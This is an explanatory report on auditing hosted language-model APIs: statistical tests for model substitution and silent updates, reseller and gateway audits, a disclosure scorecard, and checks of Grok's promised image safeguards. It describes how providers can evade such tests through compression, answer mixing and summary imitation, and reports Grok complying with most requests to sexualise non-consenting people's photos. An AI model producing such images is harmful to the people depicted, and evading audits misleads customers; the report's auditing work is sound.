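Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts with an average of ten answers each. At a false positive rate of 5%, their test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked versions of five models. It detected replacement by a different model every time, except between some members of the Llama family, where its power was about 75%. Auditing one endpoint (one model at one host) cost less than a dollar per set of prompts.

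### Ranking one answer against a hundred

Sending the same prompt ten times is unusual behaviour for a customer, and a provider could learn to recognise it. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, ask each question only once:

1. The tester sends the API 100 prompts taken from real conversations, and generates 100 answers to each with a trusted local copy.
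2. The local copy scores every answer by how far down its own list of likely next tokens each chosen token was.
3. The tester works out where the API's answer falls among the local ones. If it scores higher than 62 of the 100, its position is 0.62.
4. If the two models are the same, the 100 positions should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test flags the API if they are so uneven that chance would produce such a result less than 5% of the time.

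Zhu and colleagues varied the share of requests going to a compressed model from none to all, and averaged the test's power over that range. The average was between 0.39 and 0.64 for 4-bit versions of three models, and between 0.05 and 0.13 for 8-bit versions. A test that flagged 5% of providers at random would score 0.05, so for two of the three models the test was practically no better than chance at detecting 8-bit compression. MMD averaged 0.04 and 0.09 for those two, so it wasn't reliable either.

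### Honest settings and API-TAIL

Both tests compare the API with a local copy running under one set of settings, but honest providers use different settings. They may lower the temperature, add standing instructions, or penalize repetition, all of which change the output without changing the model. A strict threshold therefore flags honest providers, and a threshold loose enough to pass them all may miss a real substitution.

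Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, address this by separating changes to the whole batch of answers from changes to a few. A lower temperature makes all the answers more predictable, while partial substitution adds some answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. In their test, published in October 2026, a local copy of the claimed model reads each of the API's answers and calculates a score:

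```
z = (actual surprise - expected surprise) / standard deviation
```

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability. The expected value and standard deviation are calculated for text that the model itself would write in that context. The tester finds the temperature at which the whole batch's scores add up to about zero, which accounts for most of the effect of the provider's settings. The test then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the provider if there are more than the claimed model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 honest configurations.

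For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the threshold was 7 strange-looking answers out of 200. If a provider sends 10% of requests to another model, about 20 of the 200 answers come from the substitute. Around 8 of those have to look strange for the test to detect the substitution, or fewer if some of the genuine answers also look strange.

An audit takes 200 requests, which cost less than $0.16, and two to eight minutes on a graphics chip. Mei and colleagues tested it on 26 endpoints that they believed served the model they named, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on any of them. When a different model answered 10% of the requests, the audit detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In the other three, the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the claimed model. In one of those three, the audit never detected the substitution at 10% of requests,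 and it detected it less than 10% of the time even when the substitute answered a quarter of them.

Honest settings greatly affected how often the test flagged a provider. When the researchers left repetition-type penalties out of their list of honest configurations, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own API in 26.9% of audits, compared with 3.5% when they included them. Another provider, which may well be serving the right model, openly adds its own instructions to every request. The test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

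Adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests, given the same honest configurations and 200 requests, never detected 10% substitution by the previous Qwen release or by a smaller relative of Gemma. Mei and colleagues adapted these competing tests themselves, so the comparison may favour *API-TAIL*. The two main results also depend on simulated substitution and on the assumption that the 26 endpoints were honest. The researchers simulated substitution by mixing real answers from the substitutes with answers they had generated themselves, and judged the endpoints honest from public information and a short check of the temperature setting.

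### Compression, mixing and hidden probabilities

Cai and colleagues examined how a provider could evade the tests that existed in early 2025. Compressing the model was enough to evade style recognition and questions about identity, and it barely changed benchmark scores. Model equality testing had a power below 20% to detect compression in smaller models, and usually close to 5%. It worked better on larger models, but when the provider randomly mixed in answers from the compressed model, making up only 20% of the total, the test's power fell to about 5%, no better than chance. A provider can also withhold token probabilities, which stops testers from comparing them but doesn't affect tests that use only text.

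These results are much worse than the 77.4% that Gao and colleagues reported for the same kind of test. This may be partly because their figure is a median that also covers watermarked and 4-bit versions, which can be easier to detect. Zhu and colleagues also found MMD weak at detecting 8-bit versions. Passing the test is therefore poor evidence that a provider hasn't compressed a model.

Testers have since made more progress on mixing than on compression. *API-TAIL* often detects a different model that answers one request in ten, but it passed hosts that used 4-bit weights when the answers were short. IRIS, the method of Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, can also estimate the share of requests that went elsewhere. It asks for random digits, which language models choose with characteristic biases, and counts the responses that would be unusual for the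 claimed model:

```
share substituted = (f - a) / (q - a)
```

Here `f` is the proportion of unusual responses from the API, `a` is the proportion from the genuine model, and `q` is the proportion from the substitute. If `f` is 23%, `a` is 5% and `q` is 65%, the substitute answered about 30% of the requests.

Using 80 queries, IRIS detected substitution 85% of the time when another model answered 30% of requests, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, which were too hard to tell apart, often because the models were closely related. To estimate the share of requests answered by the substitute, the tester needs earlier samples from it. Without them, the tester can only estimate a minimum share. A provider could also easily spot the test's requests for random digits.

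Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted hardware, meaning chips that can certify which software and model they are running. In their test, using this hardware reduced the number of tokens generated per second by less than 3% when the system handled 64 requests at once. But outsiders can't run this check by themselves, because the provider has to install the hardware and agree to publish the certificates.

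### Audits of companies that host open models

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models. They set the false positive rate at 1% and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights:

| Host | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 of 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 3 of 4 |
| Groq | 2 of 4 |
| Fireworks | 1 of 4 |
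| Replicate | 1 of 2 |
| Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai | 0 of 4 each |
| Anyscale | 0 of 1 |

Answers from Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's do. Perplexity could have substituted another model, or it could have served the right one at a lower temperature than the researchers requested. The published samples of its answers were unusually similar to one another, which fits a lower temperature. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.ai, whose endpoints all passed. He disclosed the connection, and the team published its code, so others can repeat the test.

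Formatting can also produce a false alarm. When Zhu and colleagues checked Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service, MMD flagged it in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in 19%. The service left out a space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. Once the researchers restored the space, MMD's rate fell to 21%. Both tests did flag Llama 3.2 3B at the hosts Nebius and Novita in at least 94% of trials, though neither shows what was different.

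Small differences between hosts are normal. Zhang, Zhang and Qin compared companies that offered the same open model through the gateway OpenRouter, and their test could tell 14 of 15 pairs apart. The researchers attribute these differences to compression and low-level software. If almost every pair differs, a statistically significant difference from the reference is weak evidence of substitution. The size of the difference is more informative, as is a close match with some other model.

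### Closed models and the missing reference copy

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their leading models, so outsiders can't run the rank-based test, *API-TAIL* or a comparison of token probabilities on them. Model equality testing and IRIS need only samples of text, so an outsider can test a reseller by buying reference answers from the developer's own API.

Comparing an API's answers with reference answers from the developer doesn't work for testing the developer itself. If OpenAI compressed GPT-5 for all its customers, the reference answers would come from the compressed model too, and the test would find no difference. An outsider could compare today's answers with saved ones, but would find no change if OpenAI had served the compressed version from the first day. It would also be hard to say what made the name false, because only OpenAI decides which weights are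 called GPT-5.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, proposed in October 2026 to solve this with the developer's help. Some reasoning models return a short summary of their reasoning along with the answer, and the proposal hides a signal in that summary:

1. Before the service starts, a trusted auditor gets access to each model and chooses a secret list of tokens for it, about 30% of the vocabulary.
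2. The auditor trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens in its summaries. The provider runs the add-on but can't read the list.
3. To check a response later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in its summary. Too few suggest that another model wrote it.

On four small open models, the method detected between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, with a false positive rate of 1%. Rewriting the summaries using a second language reduced the detection rate to 79% for mathematics. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate genuine summaries passed as the claimed model 63% of the time.

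The proposal's main weakness is that it tests only the summary. A provider could have the advertised model write the short summary and a cheaper model write the answer. The proposal also relies on an auditor with privileged access to make up for the missing reference copy, so a customer can't use it unless the developer takes part.

### Audits of gateways and resellers

The audits of closed models have treated the developer's API as genuine and tested the companies that resell access to it. For *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) collected 660 answers from each of 24 models through the developers' own APIs. They trained a classifier to recognise each model by features such as the correctness of its answers and the number of reasoning steps. They then sent the same 55 questions to ten commercial gateways, five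 times each.

The classifier classified 97% of the answers from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5. Across the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13% to 97%, and it was below half for three of them. One gateway also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its published prices implied.

The gateway may have replaced fewer than 87% of the answers, even though the classifier attributed only 13% to GPT-5. The classifier learned to recognize GPT-5 from answers sent through OpenAI's API, and a gateway that adds instructions or shortens answers could change the features the classifier relies on. Lin and colleagues measured its accuracy only on the developers' own APIs, so its false alarm rate for an honest gateway is unknown. They also concealed the gateways' names, so customers can't use the results to choose one.

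Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer models in countries where the developers don't, without saying where they get access. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of which had been through peer review. Between September and December 2025 they tested three services, with eight models each, using LLMmap, a program that compares answers to set questions with those of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 matched a model other than the one advertised:

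| What the answers matched | Endpoints |
|---|---|
| A small open model from another developer | 4 |
| A larger or newer model from the same developer | 4 |
| DeepSeek's chat model instead of its reasoning model | 2 |
| A particular dated release of DeepSeek's chat model | 1 |

Only the first and third rows fit the usual explanation that a reseller is cutting costs. A company has little reason to sell GPT-5 mini and serve the more expensive GPT-5, so some of these matches may be errors. In a trial with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, 24 endpoints should produce about one false alarm, so chance alone can't explain 11 flagged endpoints. But the trial had only three honest endpoints, which probably didn't cover the range of settings that resellers use.

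Even the most striking result is uncertain. LLMmap matched the model that two services offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. Yet the services' model scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics competition, which a model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly have done. LLMmap picks the closest match among its reference models, and in both cases even the closest was fairly distant. The services may have been using a stronger model that wasn't in the reference set, or GPT-5 with altered settings. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

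LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model's accuracy on a medical exam was about 37% there, compared with 84% through Google's API. The researchers suspect that the resellers served the right model but turned off or limited its reasoning to save money. The three services' scores were almost identical, so they may have shared a supplier, or something in the researchers' requests may have worked differently outside Google's API.

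## Detecting unannounced changes and checking promised safeguards

An outsider who has no trusted copy of a closed model can still detect changes in its behaviour through repeated probing, which means sending the same prompts at regular intervals and looking for differences in the answers that chance can't explain. Unlike a one-time identity test, repeated probing can reveal a silent update, a change in a deployed system's behaviour that the company hasn't publicly tied to a named version and date. It can also test a promise that a chatbot will refuse certain requests.

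### How repeated probing works

1. The tester fixes a set of prompts and settings and keeps them the same throughout.
2. During a baseline period, the tester collects answers to learn how much they vary when nothing has changed.
3. At each later check, the tester sends the prompts again and calculates a statistic, a single number for how far the new answers differ from the baseline.
4. If the statistic passes a threshold set in advance, the tester treats it as an alarm, checks whether the difference lasts, and looks for an announcement that explains it.

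The threshold for raising an alarm has to account for the number of checks. A tester who checks every hour runs 8,760 tests a year. With a false positive rate of 5% per test, a model that never changed would set off about 438 alarms. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which gives each test a false positive rate of about 1 in 175,000. The chance of any false alarm in the year is then at most 5%, but the tester will miss more small changes.

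### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as mathematics, coding and medical exam questions. Its best-known result is that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

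The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study had partly measured the format of the answers. The study counted code as a failure if it didn't run exactly as GPT-4 returned it, and the June version put formatting marks around its code, so correct code could fail. The result for prime numbers has a similar weakness. On a list with equal numbers of primes and composites, a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Chen, Zaharia and Zou attribute part of the drop to GPT-4 following instructions to reason step by step less often. GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task over the same months.

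The study is good evidence that behaviour changed between the two versions, which matters to a customer whose software expects a particular format. But OpenAI offered them as separate versions, so the study isn't evidence of a silent update.

Other researchers tried to monitor models continuously. *ChatLog* (2023) asked ChatGPT questions from 21 benchmarks, some daily and others monthly. A later project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

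### Tracking the probabilities of one token

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost to almost nothing. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities that the API returns for the likeliest tokens, usually between 5 and 20 of them. These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because providers process each request alongside other customers' requests and on different chips. The researchers therefore compare averages over many requests:

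```
S = average over tokens of |mean log probability before - mean log probability after|
```

Suppose the API returns two tokens. The first token's average falls from −0.2 to −0.4, and the second's rises from −2.1 to −1.7, so `S` is (0.2 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.3. As in model equality testing, the tester reshuffles the answers to see how often chance would produce a value that high.

The team tried the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, some changed by only a single step of further training. An altered model scored higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a short mathematics exam and 67.0% for model equality testing. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap, so the method's clearest advantage over the exam is its price. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for the exam and $146 for model equality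 testing.

The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They raised an alarm only if `S` was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An `S` of 1.0 means token probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so this alarm was far less sensitive than the laboratory test. The alarm went off 37 times.

Chauvin and colleagues conclude that undisclosed changes are pervasive whether or not a model's weights are open, but their counts suggest a large difference. OpenAI, xAI and Azure had three suspected changes in a combined 11.3 years of observation, or 0.27 per endpoint per year. The other seven companies, which mostly host open models, had 34 in 31.5 years, or 1.08 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's own API had none in 6.9 years, which supports its promise of consistent snapshots, although a small change could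 have gone undetected.

No provider confirmed any of the changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. At least one alarm was probably trivial. At the host Chutes, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a superficial change in how the system converts tokens to text.

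### Prompts on the border between two answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents B3IT, a method for detecting changes to a model from its text output alone. The team developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through the gateway OpenRouter returned token probabilities. At a temperature of zero, a model should always choose the most likely token. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny rounding differences decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the model can break the tie, after which the same token appears every time.

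The tester finds such prompts by sending many very short ones three times each and keeping those whose answers differ. The tester then collects 50 answers to each of five border prompts as a baseline, and three answers to each at every later check.

If two answers to a prompt are equally likely, three responses from an unchanged model will all agree 25% of the time (2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2), so using one prompt would cause frequent false alarms. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is about 1 in 1,000. The researchers averaged the differences over the prompts and, in their live monitoring, counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. In the laboratory, an altered model scored higher than an unaltered one about 90% of the time, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best competing method that used only text reached 88% and cost $67.

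The team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral 7B to a different model, Ministral 3 14B. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have been using the wrong model without knowing it. Two changes to DeepSeek V3 at other hosts may be related to a similar redirection that Together AI announced on January 23. The other five have no known explanation.

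Neither method can show what changed. In 2025, for example, Grok's behaviour on X changed three times after someone altered its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives with each request. xAI blamed two incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A change detector might have caught all three, but its alarms would have looked much like those for a new model. The tester also has to search the company's announcements before calling a change unannounced.

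### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined those announcements. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, has 29 questions about what a company discloses, such as whether customers can fix a version, whether a changelog covers changes in behaviour, and whether safety evaluations name the exact version tested. They applied it to nine developers that sell access to their own models:

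| Developer | Points | Share of the points available |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% |
| Google | 18 | 48.6% |
| xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek | 15 each | 40.5% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% |

The reported mean is 44.4%, or 16.4 points out of 37. Cohere and AI21 could earn only 35 points because two questions about consumer chatbots didn't apply to them. Averaging the percentages in the table gives 45.0%.

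The totals matter less than a few individual answers:

| What the developer provides | Developers |
|---|---|
| Names that include a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to fix a version | 5 of 9 |
| A list showing which version each alias currently points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

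Outsiders can't always tell which version of a model a safety test covered. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which reports its safety tests, gives results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. The API offers dated versions such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and the card doesn't state which of these OpenAI tested. DeepSeek kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months, so a safety test of `deepseek-chat` needs a date to show which release was tested.

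Anthropic is the only developer that names the exact version, and Abraham and Bucknall consider even its disclosure partial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version, but some dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions, including some without safeguards. Customers also can't confirm that the API runs the version named in the card, because Anthropic itself supplies the name in each response.

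The scorecard measures disclosure, so it doesn't show how often a company changes its models without announcing it. One person assigned all the scores. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported them but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how closely two raters would agree. The one-point gap between OpenAI and Cohere therefore tells us nothing. The researchers also found that no developer offers a way to confirm which system it is serving. This finding is more reliable because they searched for exceptions and a reader could refute it with a single example.

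### What a content hash proves

Abraham and Bucknall also scored seven hosts on four questions. Six got three points out of four, and Fireworks AI got two. The scale is too short to show some differences between hosts. Only Together AI disclosed how far it had compressed each model, and only Replicate identified its deployments by content hashes, but both got the same score as Amazon Bedrock.

A content hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone alters the file, even slightly. Replicate labels each version of a model with such a hash and keeps older versions available. A researcher can record the hash during a safety test and request that version a year later. If Replicate computes and applies its hashes honestly, the researcher gets the same packaged model.

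Abraham and Bucknall overstate what an outsider can check when they write that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the served model is "bit-identical" to the evaluated one. The customer receives a hash and an answer, and can't calculate the hash from the answer. A customer who has a copy of the package can confirm that it matches the hash, but not that Replicate's computers used that package for a particular request. A dishonest or faulty host could display the right hash and run something else. The hash also covers only the packaged files, so it wouldn't change if the host switched chips or added a separate filter to screen the answers.

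The hash is still useful because it makes the host's claim precise. If a change detector raises an alarm while the hash stays the same, either something outside the package has changed or the hash is false. With an alias such as `deepseek-chat`, the host could reply that it never promised to keep the model the same.

### Anthropic's degraded answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. Some suspected that Anthropic had secretly compressed its models to save money. Anthropic investigated and published explanations, so the complaints can be compared with the company's account.

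On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) acknowledged two bugs, which had affected Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped find them. Anthropic was still looking into complaints about Opus 4.1. Its full account, on September 17, described three bugs, as summarised in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025):

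- Anthropic's systems sent some requests to servers set up for a different length of input. In the worst hour, on August 31, this affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.
- A misconfiguration corrupted some answers from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, starting on August 25.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares the model's code for a chip, affected how Haiku 3.5 chose its words for almost two weeks.

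The users were therefore right that quality had fallen, and those who complained about Opus 4.1 did so before Anthropic had found the cause. Anthropic also admitted that it had taken too long to notice the faults, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. But the complaints did little to identify the cause, because the three bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms, resulting in what Anthropic called "a confusing mix of reports".

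Anthropic denied the suspected cost-cutting and wrote that it would "never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load". Outsiders can partly test this by probing the model every hour for several weeks, which should show a daily cycle if quality falls whenever demand is high. They can't test Anthropic's explanation of the bugs, which rests on its internal records.

Repeated probing might also have missed the first bug. Even in the worst hour, 84% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the right servers, and follow-up requests tended to go to the same kind of server as the first. A tester with a single account could have seen nothing wrong for days while another customer repeatedly got bad answers. Anthropic reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one request sent to the wrong servers. Probing from several accounts would have been more likely to detect the bug.

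If Anthropic's account is right, the faults were in the systems around the models, so Anthropic didn't break its promise to keep the same underlying model behind each ID. A tester could have correctly reported that the answers had changed, but would have been wrong to say that Anthropic had swapped the model.

A second episode shows why it matters which part of a product outsiders test. In spring 2026, users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, complained for six weeks about its quality. Anthropic traced the problem to three product changes, made in March and April, that affected different users at different times. *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the API and the model's weights were unaffected. A tester who checked only the API would therefore have found nothing, even though the complaints were justified. Anthropic rejected the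 charge that it hadn't been transparent, telling Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full, but it did so only after users had spent weeks with unexplained changes.

### Grok after X's announcement

Testers check a promised restriction by repeatedly making requests that the system should refuse and recording the share that succeed. In January 2026, several groups did this with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of X, Musk's social network, had been asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children.

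On January 14, X announced that it had "implemented technological measures to prevent the Grok account" from editing images to show real people in revealing clothing (quoted in Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). X also said it would block users from generating such images "via the Grok account and in Grok in X" in places where this was illegal. Neither quoted passage mentions Grok's separate app and website.

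AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) measured what the Grok account posted publicly. In a sample of 20,000 images from the last week of December, about half showed people in minimal clothing. By January 13–14 the share was below 10%. That suggests a real improvement on X, but most or all of it came before the announcement. The share would also fall if fewer people asked for such images, even if Grok refused no more often.

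The non-profit found much more explicit images on Grok's website and app. Euronews' *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (2026) reported that the non-profit examined 2,000 user conversations on January 19, and that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. This doesn't show how often Grok refused requests, since a refusal might leave no image to count. According to Diciu, Guardian journalists also used the standalone app to make sexualised clips from photographs of clothed women, and could then post them on X.

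Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a test with a known number of attempts. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok to make the images sexualised or humiliating, and often said that the person hadn't consented. The article's full text, in Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, gives these results:

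| Dates in January | Attempts | Grok complied | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had told Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. The second batch is better evidence about the new measures, because X may still have been introducing them when the first batch began, on the day of the announcement. The drop from 82% to 67% could easily be chance (z is about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 1.96), and the comparison is weaker still because several attempts came from the same conversations.

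ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request, but refusals in a limited test don't prove that a safeguard never fails. As a rule of thumb, if none of `n` attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about `3/n`. If the reporters had tried all 98 requests on each rival, that upper limit would be about 3%, still far below Grok's rate.

X and xAI didn't answer detailed questions about the results. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies", which doesn't identify any error in the test.

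### When a failed safeguard makes a statement false

A safeguard that sometimes fails doesn't necessarily make the company's statement about it false. That depends on what the company claimed:

| Claim | What would contradict it |
|---|---|
| "We have introduced measures against this" | Proof that there were no measures, which outsiders can rarely get |
| "Our measures make this much rarer" | Similar success rates for the same requests before and after |
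| "Grok can no longer do this" | One well-documented success, in a product and place that the claim covers |

X's announcement falls between these claims because "measures to prevent" can mean either that Grok no longer edits such images or only that X has tried to stop it from doing so. The Reuters results show that Grok remained easy to misuse, which is probably not what most people understood from the announcement. The Irish Examiner's text doesn't make clear whether the reporters used Grok inside X or its separate app and website. If they used the separate services, their results show a gap in the promise but don't contradict its wording. The reporters also didn't run the same requests before January 14, so they couldn't tell how much the new measures had helped.

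xAI later made a much stronger claim, in a Dutch court case brought by Offlimits, an organisation that combats online sexual abuse. On March 9, the defendants wrote to Offlimits and categorically denied that Grok could still generate non-consensual sexualised images. On the same day, Offlimits used a single photograph of a real person to make a sexualised video, and Grok didn't check for consent. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*, reports that the Amsterdam court found this enough to raise reasonable doubt about the denial. One success would have been weak evidence about how often the safeguard failed, but it directly contradicted a claim that failure was impossible.

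xAI had also argued that nobody could technically guarantee complete prevention of child sexual abuse material, while maintaining that Grok could no longer produce it. The court noted the inconsistency. If xAI had instead claimed that Grok refused at least 99% of requests to sexualise photographs of real people, Offlimits' single video wouldn't have contradicted it, but the 29 successes in 43 attempts that Reuters recorded in January would have, if Grok's safeguards were still the same.

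In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that explicit images were still available on Grok's platform. Those images could date from before the restrictions, so unless their dates show otherwise, they are evidence that xAI hadn't removed old material, not that Grok was still producing more.

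## Checking claims about users and traffic

To check how many people use a chatbot, outsiders first need to know what the company counted, and then have to estimate the behaviour of millions of people from a sample. By contrast, a tester can check a safeguard with a few dozen prompts from one account.

### How definitions change the number

| Announced figure | What it usually counts | Why it can mislead |
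|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Everyone who has signed up | Includes people who tried the product once; one person may have several accounts |
| Weekly or monthly users | Accounts or devices active at least once in the period | The monthly figure is normally higher; "active" may only mean opening the app |
| Messages or queries | Requests sent | A few heavy users, or programs, can send most of them |
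| Clicks sent to websites | Visits that begin with a link | The total can hold steady while clicks per search fall |

These counts can differ widely for a single product. On October 21, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's AI agent, as Veiga (2026), in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, reported. He added that a quarter of adopters used it daily, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. That headline counts everyone who set up an agent as having used it. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* gives two lower figures from Meta's internal data:

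| Who counts as a user | Number |
|---|---|
| Anyone who has set up an account | Over 10 million |
| Anyone who uses Muse in some way at least once a week | Over 4 million |
| Anyone who gives it at least one prompt a week | Over 3 million |
| Anyone who uses it daily | About 2.5 million (a quarter of 10 million) |

The figures may not describe the same weeks or countries. If they did, daily users would equal more than 80% of the people who prompt Muse in a given week, which seems too high. The weekly figures may be older, or Meta may count background activity. If Muse checks someone's email every morning, Meta could count that person as a daily user even on days when they didn't prompt it.

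Zuckerberg also called the figure "more than twice the level that Threads started at", but nobody can check that comparison without knowing which measure he used. He may have been comparing how many people kept using each product. He can't have meant sign-ups, because Meta announced 100 million of those for Threads, its social network, within a week of its 2023 launch.

OpenAI's user counts have a similar problem. In July 2026, it announced a billion active users of "our models" without saying over what period it had counted them. *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성* (문, 2026) placed that billion at the end of a series for ChatGPT that began with weekly users and included 800 million in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026. In early November, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT had grown from one billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, according to *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search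 Volume* (Schwartz, 2026). Either ChatGPT barely grew in August, or Fry was being imprecise, or the July figure counted something else, such as people who use OpenAI's models through other products.

Fry also said that ChatGPT's "search-like queries" had reached about a fifth of Google's volume. Southern (2026) explains in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that OpenAI counts each question that sends ChatGPT to the web. If people asked 100 questions, and ChatGPT went to the web for 40 of them and ran three searches each time, OpenAI would report 40, rather than 100 questions or 120 searches. That is a reasonable choice, but the comparison also needs a number for Google. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) point out in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* that the news report they consulted doesn't give the source of that number.

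### Five outside sources

Browsing panels record the web addresses their members visit. The best ones recruit from randomly chosen postal addresses, while others accept volunteers. Shi and colleagues used a US desktop panel run by the audience-measurement company Comscore. The panel had between 168,467 and 238,315 active households a month.

Estimates of app downloads start from the app stores' public rankings, because Apple and Google don't publish exact downloads for each app. An analytics firm gets real download numbers from some developers, works out how downloads fall with rank, and uses that pattern to estimate downloads for other apps. If the 10th-ranked app has 40,000 downloads a day and the 40th has 10,000, the firm might estimate 20,000 for the 20th.

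Network companies can rank websites by how many devices look up the sites' addresses in DNS, or by how many requests pass through the companies' own servers. A device stores an address for a while after looking it up, so one lookup may cover one visit or many.

Website owners can count the visitors a chatbot or search engine sends them, because browsers often send a referrer, the address of the site where the user clicked the link. Of the five sources, only population surveys collect answers directly from people. Those answers depend on what people remember, and someone who reads an AI summary in a search engine may not think of it as using AI.

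| Source | What it misses | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|
| Browsing panel | Often phones and apps; work computers; several people on one device | Advertisers, investors and other subscribers; sometimes academics or foundations |
| App-store estimate | Use on the web; whether people keep using the app | App developers and investors |
| Network ranking | The number of people; which requests come from programs | The network company |
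| Referral log | People who read the answer and don't click; visits with no referrer | The website's owner |
| Survey | Forgotten use; how many messages people send | Foundations, media companies and sometimes AI developers |

None of these sources measures API use well. A network ranking may include lookups of an API's address, but one lookup could come from a hobbyist or from a company with a million customers. Automated visits also inflate network rankings and some logs, and website owners have trouble telling bots from people.

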